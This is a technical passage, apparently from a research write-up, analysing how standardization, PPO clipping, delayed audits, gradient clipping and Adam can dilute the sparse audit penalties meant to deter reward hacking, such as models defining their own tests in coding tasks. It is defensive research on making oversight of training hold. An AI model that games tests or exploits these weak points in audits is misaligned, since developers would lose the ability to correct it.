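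When real solutions are also present, $2b - a$ no longer exactly reverses the hack's advantage. In the group with one hack, one real solution and six failures, it changes the hack's centered advantage from +0.75 to −1. Proposition 4 replaces $b$ with the average reward of the group's non-hack answers. The caught hack would then receive −0.71, which changes its advantage to exactly −0.75 and leaves the differences among the other seven answers unchanged. The developer has to audit every accepted answer in the group to compute this reward.

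With scaled penalties, the choice between $b$ and $2b - a$ matters much less if the training code standardizes. At an audit probability of 1%, a caught hack receives a reward of −99 if the target is 0 and −199 if the target is −1, but standardization turns both into an advantage of about −2.47.

### Standardizing over the whole batch

A developer can compute the standard deviation over all answers in a batch instead of over each group. The same proof applies, with the batch size in place of $K$. For 256 answers the bound is 255/16, or about 15.9, which allows a larger penalty than the bound of 2.47 does.

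When an audit catches a hack, the penalty also weakens the training signal from the rest of the batch. If a quarter of the answers are accepted and no audit catches a hack, the standard deviation is 0.43, and an accepted answer's advantage is 2.3 higher than a rejected one's. One reward of −199 raises the standard deviation to about 12.5 and shrinks that difference to 0.08. A real solution to an unrelated problem then has about a twenty-ninth of its usual effect.

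Deterrence still fails in the running example. Suppose 13 of the 256 answers are hacks. A hack's average advantage is about +1.7 without audits and about +1.4 with the scaled penalty and an audit probability of 1%. It turns negative only when the audit probability rises above about 7%. That threshold is much lower than 50% or 27%, but a developer would still have to run about seven times as many audits as at 1%.

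*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents with convergence guarantees, proves that batch-wide standardization preserves those guarantees, while dividing by each group's own standard deviation breaks them. Batch-wide standardization uses the same constants for every answer, so it doesn't change which policy is best for that batch. But this argument assumes the batch's rewards are fixed. Under sparse audits, the divisor depends on which answers happen to be audited, and it is large in exactly those batches that contain a penalty. Standardization therefore removes almost all the weight from the batches that should compensate for rewarded hacking in other batches, which keep their full weight.

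According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the GRPO trainer in TRL can also subtract the group's mean and divide by the batch's standard deviation. The documentation credits this combination to *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) and describes it as more robust. In the running example, a caught hack would then have an advantage of about −14, and the other seven answers in its group would have about +2 each. If a quarter of the answers in another group were accepted, each accepted answer would have an advantage of only about +0.06.

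### Why developers standardize

Standardization keeps the scale of the rewards from affecting the size of an update. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the update unchanged, so one learning rate works for many reward functions. Hugging Face warns that, without the division, update sizes depend on the raw reward scale and on which answers are in the batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* describes normalization as an established way to reduce gradient variance and stabilize training.

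There is also a theoretical case for dividing by each group's own standard deviation. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that the variance of a prompt's pass-or-fail rewards limits how quickly the gradient for that prompt can change as the parameters move. When the variance is low, the gradient changes slowly, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation produces one.

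They prove that GRPO then has a better convergence bound than REINFORCE if the average standard deviation within prompts is below 0.4. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts. In their experiments on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, standardizing within groups beat both standardizing across the batch and not standardizing. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

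The argument doesn't apply to scaled penalties. The variance of pass-or-fail rewards depends only on how often the policy solves the prompt. With scaled penalties, a catch in the group of eight raises the variance from 0.21 to almost 5,000, even though the prompt and the policy haven't changed. Dividing by the spread then makes the step for that group about 150 times smaller, although the gradient is no more likely to change quickly than before the audit.

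Standardization also shifts training toward prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, in large groups, dividing by the spread multiplies the weight on improving a prompt by $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the probability that the policy solves it. This factor is 2 for a prompt solved half the time and about 4.6 for one solved 5% or 95% of the time.

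The formula can be applied to Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with known success rates for one language model. Problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total gradient when dividing by the spread and 13.9% without the division. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so unlike in a language model, progress on one prompt could not harm another. At equal learning rates, the division also makes every step at least twice as large, which may explain part of the gain.

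The extra weight on hard prompts can help a policy learn from a rare correct answer, but it also applies to a rare hack. When a hack is the only accepted answer in a group of eight, dividing by the spread multiplies its advantage by 2.8, compared with 1.9 when half the group is accepted.

### The case for dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, consider the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a bias. They derive the policy gradient for the expected reward, which contains no standard deviation. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The resulting advantage is $(K-1)/K$ times the difference between an answer's reward and the average reward of the other answers in the group. That average is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on the answer being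 scored, and the learning rate can absorb the constant factor.

Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the length of each answer, which shrinks the update from each token in a long answer. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing steadily longer, and wrong answers became much shorter than with GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing by length matters less for deterrence, since it scales a given hack's reward and penalty by the same factor.

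Later experiments varied only the standardization. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, compared dividing by the spread within each group, dividing by the spread within each minibatch, and not normalizing. It found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of answer length. The developers chose minibatch normalization to avoid the bias toward easy and hard questions.

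*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Its rewards were graded scores instead of passes and failures. A group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 has much larger differences in quality than a group with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but standardization gives both the same advantages, −1, 0 and +1. Instead of dividing, the training code multiplied centered advantages by a fixed factor of 6. A fixed factor doesn't depend on the audit draw, so a developer using scaled penalties could control the size of ordinary updates with one and keep the expected gradient's direction.

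Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how completely standardization can cancel the size of a reward. Wang trained language-model agents on text-based household tasks and added a small reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the task rewards were identical, so the prediction rewards could account for most of the spread. Dividing by that spread turned these small rewards into large advantages.

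Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward. The advantages reached a magnitude of 7 to 9 in all three runs, with no trend across coefficients, and the agents ended with success rates of at most 1%. The advantages could exceed the bound of 2.47 because the program pooled up to 200 steps from several attempts before standardizing, which raises the bound to about 14. Removing only the division returned the agents to the level of training without the prediction reward. A reward that accounts for most of the spread within its group loses its scale when the program divides by that spread, which is why the tiny reward in Wang's runs became large and the huge penalty in the audit example becomes small.

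Centering also has a statistical flaw, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. Groups in which all answers pass or all fail produce no update, so training learns only from mixed groups. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, mixed groups of eight answers have an average pass rate of about 15%. The mean of a mixed group therefore tends to overstate the policy's success rate on a hard prompt, and a correct answer gets too small an advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias, because the standard deviation comes from the same selected groups.

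This flaw doesn't contradict Lemma 1, which proves that scaled penalties give centered advantages the right average when all groups are included, even unanimous ones. Yang and colleagues confirm that the group mean is unbiased when no groups are left out. A developer who discards unanimous groups should do so after the audits. Before an audit, a group of eight accepted answers looks unanimous even if some are hacks, and discarding it then would also discard any penalty for those hacks.

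In experiments on ordinary pass-or-fail training, neither standardized nor centered advantages were clearly better. For scaled penalties at low audit probabilities, centering is clearly better on arithmetic grounds, so Li and colleagues left out the division in their main runs with scaled penalties. The drawback is that the full size of the penalty reaches the next stage of training.

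## PPO's limit on the probability ratio

PPO and GRPO stop lowering the probability of a penalized answer once it has dropped about 20% below its value at sampling. If training takes several update steps on each batch, a larger penalty mostly makes the probability reach this limit sooner. The limit has no effect in the first step on a fresh batch, so the full penalty applies when training takes only one step per batch. Audits that finish late cause separate problems, because the policy has changed by then.

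### The clipped objective

Let $w$ be an answer's probability ratio, its current probability divided by its probability at sampling. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, defined PPO's objective as the average over samples of

$$\min\big(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

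Inside the range the two terms are equal, and the gradient is $A\,\nabla_\theta w = wA\,s$, where $s$ is again the gradient of the log-probability. Outside it, the gradient is still $wA\,s$ if the first term is smaller. If the second term is smaller, the objective is constant and the gradient is zero. That gives four cases, which Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, work through one by one:

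| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Full gradient | Zero |
| Negative advantage | Zero | Full gradient |

PPO stops raising the probability of a rewarded answer once the answer is 20% more likely than when it was sampled. If other updates have made the answer less likely, PPO continues to raise its probability. PPO stops penalizing a caught hack once the hack's probability has fallen by 20%. If the hack has become more likely since sampling, PPO lowers its probability with a gradient multiplied by the probability ratio, which has no upper bound.

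Colletti and Holzinger prove that PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient as an unclipped objective with an added penalty for drifting from the old policy. The coefficient of this drift penalty is $-wA$ in the two cases where clipping makes the gradient zero, and zero everywhere else. For a caught hack with an advantage of −199 and a ratio of 0.79, the coefficient is about 157. If the audit penalty were ten times as large, the coefficient would also be about ten times as large, and the drift penalty's gradient would still cancel the unclipped objective's gradient.

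### When the limit takes effect

Schulman and colleagues point out that every probability ratio is 1 at the first update on a fresh batch, so clipping has no effect. Li and colleagues trained with a clipped objective, but their proof that scaled penalties keep the expected gradient correct covers only this first update.

Developers often take more than one optimizer step per batch because generating answers takes a lot of compute. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) used four steps per batch. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) split batches of 128 into minibatches of 16 for mathematics, which gives eight steps. If each minibatch is used only once, a caught hack's ratio is usually still close to 1 when its minibatch is processed, so it receives nearly the full penalty. The limit matters more when training reuses the same answers or when the answers are old.

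### How many batches need a catch

Consider a stylized policy in which the hack is a single action. Suppose that each batch moves the hack's probability all the way to its limit, so a batch with a catch multiplies it by 0.8 and a batch without one multiplies it by 1.2. If a share $q$ of batches contains a catch, the average change in log-probability per batch is

$$q\ln 0.8 + (1-q)\ln 1.2 .$$

This is negative only if

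$$q > \frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln 1.2 - \ln 0.8} \approx 45\%.$$

In the running example, only 12% of batches contain a catch. The hack's probability would therefore grow by about 14% per batch and double in about five batches. Raising the penalty from 200 to 2,000 would make no difference, because the condition doesn't depend on the penalty's size.

Audits catch the hack more often as it spreads, and it would stop spreading when about 23% of answers were hacks. To stop it at 5%, the developer would have to audit about 4.7% of answers, or 12 per batch instead of 2.6.

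Other hacks in the same batch also help keep the probability near the limit. A batch with one caught hack contains about a dozen uncaught ones. Once the ratio drops below 0.8, the caught hack contributes no gradient, but the uncaught ones have positive advantages, so their full gradients still push the probability up.

The assumption that ordinary rewards raise the hack's probability by 20% per batch is extreme. With a smaller learning rate, a large penalty may still lower the probability to PPO's limit, while ordinary rewards raise it by much less than PPO allows. The following table gives both changes in log-probability.

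| Rise in the hack's probability per batch without a catch | Largest fall, as a multiple of that rise | Share of batches that need a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12% |
| 1% | 22 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 223 | 0.4% |

The running example's 12% is enough if the probability of uncaught hacks rises by no more than about 3% per batch. If it rises by less than about 0.1%, even the update from an advantage of −199 stays within the limit, so the limit doesn't reduce the penalty's effect.

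Developers can also set the two limits separately. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses a rule called Clip-Higher that raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, so that unlikely but good answers can gain probability faster. In the stylized policy, this raises the required share of batches from 45% to 53%. Lowering the lower limit reduces the required share. With an upper limit of 1.2 and a lower limit of about 0.26, catches in 12% of batches would be enough.

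### Overshooting the limit

PPO removes the gradient only after the ratio has crossed the limit, so a single large step can go far beyond it. In the one-parameter policy from an earlier section, one update with a reward of −199 started at a ratio of 1 and lowered the hack's probability from 5% to about 0.00025%.

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its benchmark tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. The paper proves that even when a sample's own gradient is zero, its ratio can move further past the limit if the gradient from the rest of the batch points that way. This condition held for 25% to 45% of samples across the tasks. Similar samples can push the ratio out, and so can momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps.

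Their remedy, called rollback, reverses the gradient on a sample once its ratio leaves the allowed range, and it improved performance in their experiments. If a step lowered the probability of a caught hack too far, rollback would raise it again. Training would then behave more like the stylized policy, in which the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

Overshooting doesn't restore the correct average when training reuses a batch. Suppose that the first update with a caught hack takes its ratio below 0.8 and that the ratios of other answers barely change. With $K$ updates per batch and a baseline of zero, an uncaught hack receives a total push of about $K$, while a caught hack receives −199 only once. The average is

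$$0.99K - 0.01\times 199 = 0.99K - 1.99.$$

With one update this is −1, the same as under a full audit. With two updates it is almost zero. With four it is about +2, whereas a full audit without clipping would give −4. The penalty still has a large effect on the batch in which it occurs, but over four updates it counts only once, while the rewards for uncaught hacks count four times.

### Tokens and whole answers

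When training language models, PPO and GRPO usually compute a separate ratio for each token, and these ratios multiply across an answer. If each of 100 tokens falls to 0.8 times its old probability, the whole answer becomes about five billion times less likely. The 45% condition therefore doesn't apply to the probability of a complete answer.

It may still describe the token at which the policy commits to a hack. In the LeetCode environment, a hack begins when the model starts to define its own test function, and the tokens after that may follow almost automatically. If the policy starts a hack half the time, the limit stops the penalty from pushing that probability below 40%, unless a gradient step overshoots.

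Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) applies the limit to the whole answer. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UP*, describe its ratio as

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it changes much less than a typical single-token ratio. Liu and Chen accordingly used $\varepsilon = 0.0004$ for GSPO. With that setting, the probability of a 1,000-token answer can fall to 0.67 or rise to 1.49 times its old value before its gradient vanishes. If every batch reached one of these limits, about half of all batches would need a catch.

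After ordinary training on mathematics problems, GSPO averaged 60.2% on five benchmarks in a comparison by Fan and colleagues, while GRPO averaged 55.8%. For a caught hack, however, a sequence-level limit like GSPO's removes the penalty from every token, including any deciding token whose probability has hardly changed.

### Late audits

The calculations so far assume that the audit finishes before the answer is used for training. If experts have a backlog, a verdict may arrive many batches later. The ratio then compares the current policy with the older one that generated the answer.

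Suppose the hack's probability was 1% when the policy wrote the answer and is 4% when the verdict arrives. The ratio is 4, so standard PPO turns an advantage of −199 into a push of −796. The larger push is correct on average, because the old policy produced this hack only a quarter as often as the current one. In the notation of the earlier proof, averaging $w\,(Z/p)\,HLs$ over answers from the old policy gives the average of $HLs$ over answers from the current policy. Moya and colleagues derive their audit estimator for a fixed policy, and the ratio extends the estimator to a policy that has changed since sampling.

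The correction fails if the hack has become less common. If its probability has fallen from 5% to 3.5%, the ratio is 0.7 and PPO's clipping discards the penalty. Without clipping, the penalty's push on the hack's probability would be −139.

Large ratios also make updates unstable. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training agents for the video game *Honor of Kings*. Many machines played at once, and the samples came from versions of the policy that could differ considerably from the current one. When a sample had a negative advantage and a very large ratio, the product had no lower bound. Their solution, dual-clip PPO, changes the objective for negative advantages to

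$$\max\Big(\min\big(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\ cA\Big),$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $c = 3$. Their agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against strong human players. The paper's ablation experiments removed or changed other parts of the system, so the result doesn't show how much dual-clip contributed.

Dual-clip works poorly with late audits. When the ratio exceeds 3, the objective equals $cA$, which is constant, so the gradient is zero. The penalty therefore has no effect on a hack whose probability grew from 1% to 4% while its audit was pending, and the hacks exempted this way are those that have spread fastest. At the stylized policy's growth of 20% per batch, a delay of seven batches would be enough to push the ratio above 3.

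Token-level ratios make this less likely but also weaken the correction. If an answer's probability has quadrupled through equal changes in 100 tokens, each token's ratio is only 1.014. Dual-clip then has no effect, but each token's penalty grows by only 1.4% instead of quadrupling. If most of the change is in one deciding token, that token's ratio can exceed 3 and its penalty disappears.

### Separating the two old policies

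PPO uses the old policy for two purposes. It corrects for the difference between the current policy and the one that wrote the answers, and it limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, observe that these purposes don't require the same old policy. The correction needs the policy that wrote the answer, which they call the behavior policy. The limit needs only a recent policy, which they call the proximal policy. Their objective is the average of

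$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\big(vA,\ \text{clip}(v,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad v = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

For a late audit, the developer can use the policy from just before the update as the proximal policy. The ratio $v$ then starts at 1, so the first step applies the full penalty, with the correct weight for the answer's age. The hack that grew from 1% to 4% receives −796, and the one that fell from 5% to 3.5% receives −139. If training takes more steps on the same data, the limit stops the penalty from lowering the first hack's probability once it reaches 3.2%, 0.8 times its current value.

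Hilton and colleagues tested the objective on 16 video games by delaying the training data by a fixed number of iterations. Performance hardly declined until the data were about eight iterations old (more than 500,000 game steps). When they used the recent policy for both purposes, even slightly old data made training very unstable. Using the behavior policy for both slowed learning, although the extra stability helped with very old data. In these tests all the data were equally old, and there were no rare large penalties. With the audit weight, a ratio of 4 also multiplies an advantage that is already about −200, which adds variance.

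If training has already rewarded the hack when a late verdict arrives, the developer needs to apply the new advantage minus the old one for each answer. In the earlier group of eight, the caught hack's centered advantage changes from +0.75 to −174.25, a difference of −175, and the advantage of each of the other seven answers rises by 25. Alternatively, the developer can hold back the whole group until its audits finish, so that training uses each answer once, with its final advantage.

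### Variants that keep or remove more of the gradient

Su and colleagues proposed gradient-preserving clipping policy optimization (GPPO) because clipping discards useful information about bad answers. Once a bad answer's ratio falls below 0.8, its gradient is zero, and the policy has to produce more answers like it before training can lower their probability further. GPPO replaces the zero gradient with $0.8\,A\,s$, so a caught hack with an advantage of −199 keeps receiving a push of about −159 at every update on the batch. This restores the effect of a larger penalty and also removes the limit on how far repeated updates can lower the hack's probability.

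In mathematics training, GPPO scored higher than GRPO with Clip-Higher on both a mathematics and a programming benchmark, and most gradient norms stayed between 0.05 and 0.08 with either method. Gradients may not stay this stable with advantages of −199, because Su and colleagues standardized their advantages, which keeps them small. Their final model improved from 75.6% to 83.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition during reinforcement learning, but that stage also included other changes, such as an extra loss on correct answers.

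Liu and Chen instead proposed All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping (ABC-GRPO), which clips the ratio before multiplying it by the advantage and omits the minimum. The gradient is then zero whenever the ratio is outside 0.8 to 1.2, whatever the sign of the advantage. For a token with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, they list objective values of −5 for GRPO, −3 for dual-clip and −1.2 for ABC-GRPO. The gradient for this token is zero under both dual-clip and ABC-GRPO.

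They developed the method because GRPO gives every token in a failed answer the same negative advantage, including tokens that also occur in good answers. In their GRPO training, only 0.2% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40. At that ratio, a token from a caught hack with an advantage of −199 would have its gradient multiplied by about −8,000, even if the token were ordinary code that real solutions also use.

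| Method (4-billion-parameter model) | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Dual-clip | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| DAPO | 36.5% | 69.5% |
| ABC-GRPO | 38.3% | 70.3% |

These figures are averages over three mathematics benchmarks. The difference in correct answers between ABC-GRPO and DAPO was not statistically significant. Liu and Chen got about 72% of ABC-GRPO's gain over GRPO in the last column by adding only the cap for negative advantages and high ratios. The cap therefore seems useful in ordinary training, but with late audits it would cancel the penalty for any hack whose probability had grown by more than 20%.

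The methods treat a caught hack with an advantage of −199 as follows, if the hack is a single action:

| Push on the caught hack | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | −139 | −398 | −796 |
| PPO | 0 | −398 | −796 |
| Dual-clip | 0 | −398 | 0 |
| ABC-GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPPO | −159 | −398 | −796 |
| Separate old policies, first step | −139 | −398 | −796 |

As a compromise, late audits could cap the ratio's effect without removing the gradient. With a cap of 3, a hack whose ratio is 4 would receive a push of −597, three quarters of the correct push. CISPO, a method from the developers of MiniMax-M1, also keeps a gradient for every token. According to Su and colleagues, CISPO limits the push for negative advantages, while GPPO does not.

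Fan and colleagues' method, UP, removes the upper limit on the ratio for answers with positive advantages and keeps clipping for those with negative advantages. Combined with GRPO, it averaged 61.3% on the five mathematics benchmarks, the highest of the 12 methods they compared. With sparse audits, this asymmetry would favor hacking, because an uncaught hack could gain probability without limit while a caught one could lose only about 20%.

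### Random rewards as a test

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave answers random rewards to test whether training methods follow the true policy gradient. If the reward has nothing to do with the answer, no policy is better than another and the expected policy gradient is zero, so average performance should stay flat.

When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems with random rewards, its performance stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method that approximates a policy gradient by regression, but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another, so part of the change may be noise rather than a consistent bias.

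A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence of bias. The policy chose between two actions with the same average reward. REINFORCE favored neither, but GRPO shifted toward the action that was more likely at the start. Clipping could contribute to this shift. An action with a probability of 90% can never reach a ratio of 1.2, so PPO's rule never removes its rewards, whereas an action that starts at 10% reaches the limit when its probability rises to 12%. GRPO also standardizes advantages, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of standardization from that of clipping.

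The difference between a scaled penalty and a full audit is also random noise that averages zero. A developer can therefore adapt the test by giving every answer, regardless of its content, a reward of −198 with 1% probability and +2 otherwise, so that the average reward is zero. With a small learning rate, a consistent change across many runs would indicate that the training code doesn't preserve the average of rare large penalties.

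### Why PPO has a limit

Schulman and colleagues introduced the limit because repeated updates on the same batch often changed the policy destructively. They compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restriction, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

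More recent language-model experiments also support limits on negative advantages. When Fan and colleagues removed all clipping while training a 14-billion-parameter model, training became unstable within 25 steps. Their unclipped method also omitted the probability ratio, so it didn't correct for answers sampled from an older version of the model. Colletti and Holzinger cite studies that attribute much of PPO's success to other implementation details, so the importance of clipping may depend on the rest of the training code.

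Rare large penalties make some restriction more necessary, since a single one can also suppress good answers. Schulman and colleagues also tried a softer restriction than a hard cutoff, subtracting $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones, from the objective. With fixed values of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 10, this method scored between 0.62 and 0.72.

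With such a penalty, a larger advantage still moves the policy further. For a single action with a small probability, the objective is highest at a ratio of about

$$w = \frac{\beta}{\beta - A}, \qquad A < \beta.$$

With $\beta = 10$, an advantage of −199 gives a ratio of about 0.05, and an advantage of +1 gives about 1.1. If every batch changed the hack's probability by the corresponding ratio, the probability would decline if at least about 3% of batches contained a catch, compared with 45% under clipping.

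A developer who wants to keep PPO's clipping can instead finish all audits before updating, and make only one update per batch. The probability ratio is then 1 for every answer, so the limit has no effect. However, each update needs fresh answers, and gradient-norm clipping can still shrink the update.

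## Limits on the whole update: gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer

After the training program combines the advantages into one gradient, two more operations can weaken the penalty before it reaches the parameters. Gradient-norm clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. The optimizer, usually Adam, then divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. Both operations also shrink what the model learns from the other answers, and both weaken the penalty more when catches are rare.

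### Clipping the length of the gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient from one batch and $C$ the limit. Gradient-norm clipping replaces $g$ with

$$\text{clip}(g) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) g,$$

which has the same direction and a length of at most $C$. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, quote a limit of 1.0 from the training reports of GPT-3 and Llama 2. Li and colleagues used the same limit in both of their environments.

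Suppose an ordinary batch in the running example has a gradient of length 0.5 and a batch with a caught hack has one of length 20. Without clipping, the second update is 40 times as long as the first. With a limit of 1, it is only twice as long. Clipping multiplies the whole gradient by 1/20, so it also cuts the effect of the real solutions in that batch to a twentieth.

With a baseline of zero, clipping shrinks the hacks' combined advantage from about −186 to about −9 in a batch with a catch, but leaves it at +13 in a batch without one. The average over all batches is about +10, compared with −13 under a full audit, so training promotes hacking. A penalty ten times as large would not help, because the gradient would be ten times as long and clipping would shrink it ten times as much. The clipping limit would have to be above about 10 for the average to turn negative, and about 20 to avoid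 clipping a batch with a single catch.

The expected gradient was correct before this step, but in general

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{clip}(g)] \neq \text{clip}(\mathbb{E}[g]).$$

In the earlier example of 99 small gradients and one large gradient in the opposite direction, clipping reversed the average update. A developer can reduce this bias by combining several batches before clipping. If one update combines eight batches that contain a single catch in total, the combined gradient has a length of about 2.5, and clipping removes 60% of the penalty instead of 95%.

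Clipping causes much less bias when nearly every batch contains a catch, because it then shrinks all updates by similar factors. The Countdown-Code runs by Li and colleagues started this way, with about 18 catches per batch. But once hacks fall to 1% of answers, about half of all batches at their audit rate contain no catch, and clipping again scales updates from batches with a catch differently from the rest.

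### Spike rules in current training

Developers usually regard a sudden long gradient as a fault. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on pretraining a language model, describes a limit of 1.0 on gradient length that took effect on only 0.16% of steps after the warmup. A second rule skipped five optimizer steps whenever the length exceeded 5, which happened twice in the run, at lengths of 5.78 and 6.88. A caught hack with a gradient of length 20 would trigger that rule every time. If the skipped steps included the batch that triggered it, the penalty would not affect the model's weights.

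Newer methods compare each gradient with the run's recent history instead of a fixed number. *CAST* (2026) tests several of them in language-model pretraining and counts a spike whenever a gradient's length exceeds twice the median of the preceding 100 steps. Between steps 501 and 5,000, its own method had one spike and another method, ZClip, had 75. The method with the fewest spikes also had the lowest validation loss. A gradient 40 times the ordinary length is far above the spike threshold, and a limit set at twice the recent median would cut it as much as the fixed limit of 1 does in the example.

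In *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), an AI agent managing the training of an image model traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to a single component. It then clipped each parameter tensor separately, with a limit based on that tensor's recent gradients, so a spike in one no longer shrank the updates of all the others. Separate clipping would help little with a caught hack, because the hack's advantage multiplies the gradient in every tensor. In another experiment, with deliberately corrupted images and labels, the agent wrote a rule that held back batches with unusually high loss. A similar automated safeguard could also remove audit penalties without the developer noticing.

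Removing the limit altogether also has risks. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes runs with simulated hardware faults. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient made Adam's average of squared gradients infinite, which froze the parameters. Training continued when clipping was on, though the loss spiked repeatedly.

### How Adam responds to one large gradient

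Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2 .$$

Both start at zero, so the program divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to correct the resulting underestimate. Calling the corrected values $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$, it changes the parameter by

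$$\Delta_t = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equally and leaves the step unchanged. Only the size of the penalty relative to other gradients matters.

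Kingma and Ba bound the step for the sparsest possible case, a gradient that has been zero at every step except the current one. If its value is now $G$, then late in training, when the corrections are close to 1, $m = (1-\beta_1)G$ and $v = (1-\beta_2)G^2$. The size of the step is therefore

$$\alpha\,\frac{(1-\beta_1)|G|}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,|G|} = \alpha\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}} \approx 3.2\,\alpha .$$

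The gradient's size cancels, so penalties of 2 and 200 move the parameter equally far. The parameter keeps moving afterward because $m$ fades gradually. After $k$ more steps, $m$ has shrunk by $\beta_1^k$ and $\sqrt v$ by $\beta_2^{k/2}$, and the total movement is

$$\alpha\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^{k} \approx 32\,\alpha .$$

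Several large gradients in a row can produce a longer step than a single one. Ten equal gradients after a long run of zeros would raise the step to about 6.5 learning rates. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves that no sequence of gradients can produce a step longer than $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_2)}$ learning rates, which is 10 with the usual settings.

### The slowdown after a catch

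Real gradients aren't zero between catches. Suppose there is no norm clipping, a parameter's gradient typically has size 1, and a caught hack produces a gradient of size 40. With plain gradient steps, the penalty would move the parameter 40 times as far as an ordinary step does. The table shows Adam's response for three values of $\beta_2$, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and movements measured in multiples of the learning rate.

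| $\beta_2$ | Total movement, zero gradients otherwise | Total movement, ordinary gradients otherwise | Size of an ordinary step just after the catch | Steps until it is back to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 32 | 25 | 62% | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 10 | 24% | 420 |
| 0.95 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 11% | 110 |

At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the squared penalty still has 37% of its original weight in $v$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, after a thousand steps, and the model learns more slowly from every answer while it decays. If the penalty were ten times as large, the total movement would rise only from 25 to 32 times the learning rate, but ordinary updates would shrink to 8% of their usual size and take about 6,500 steps to recover.

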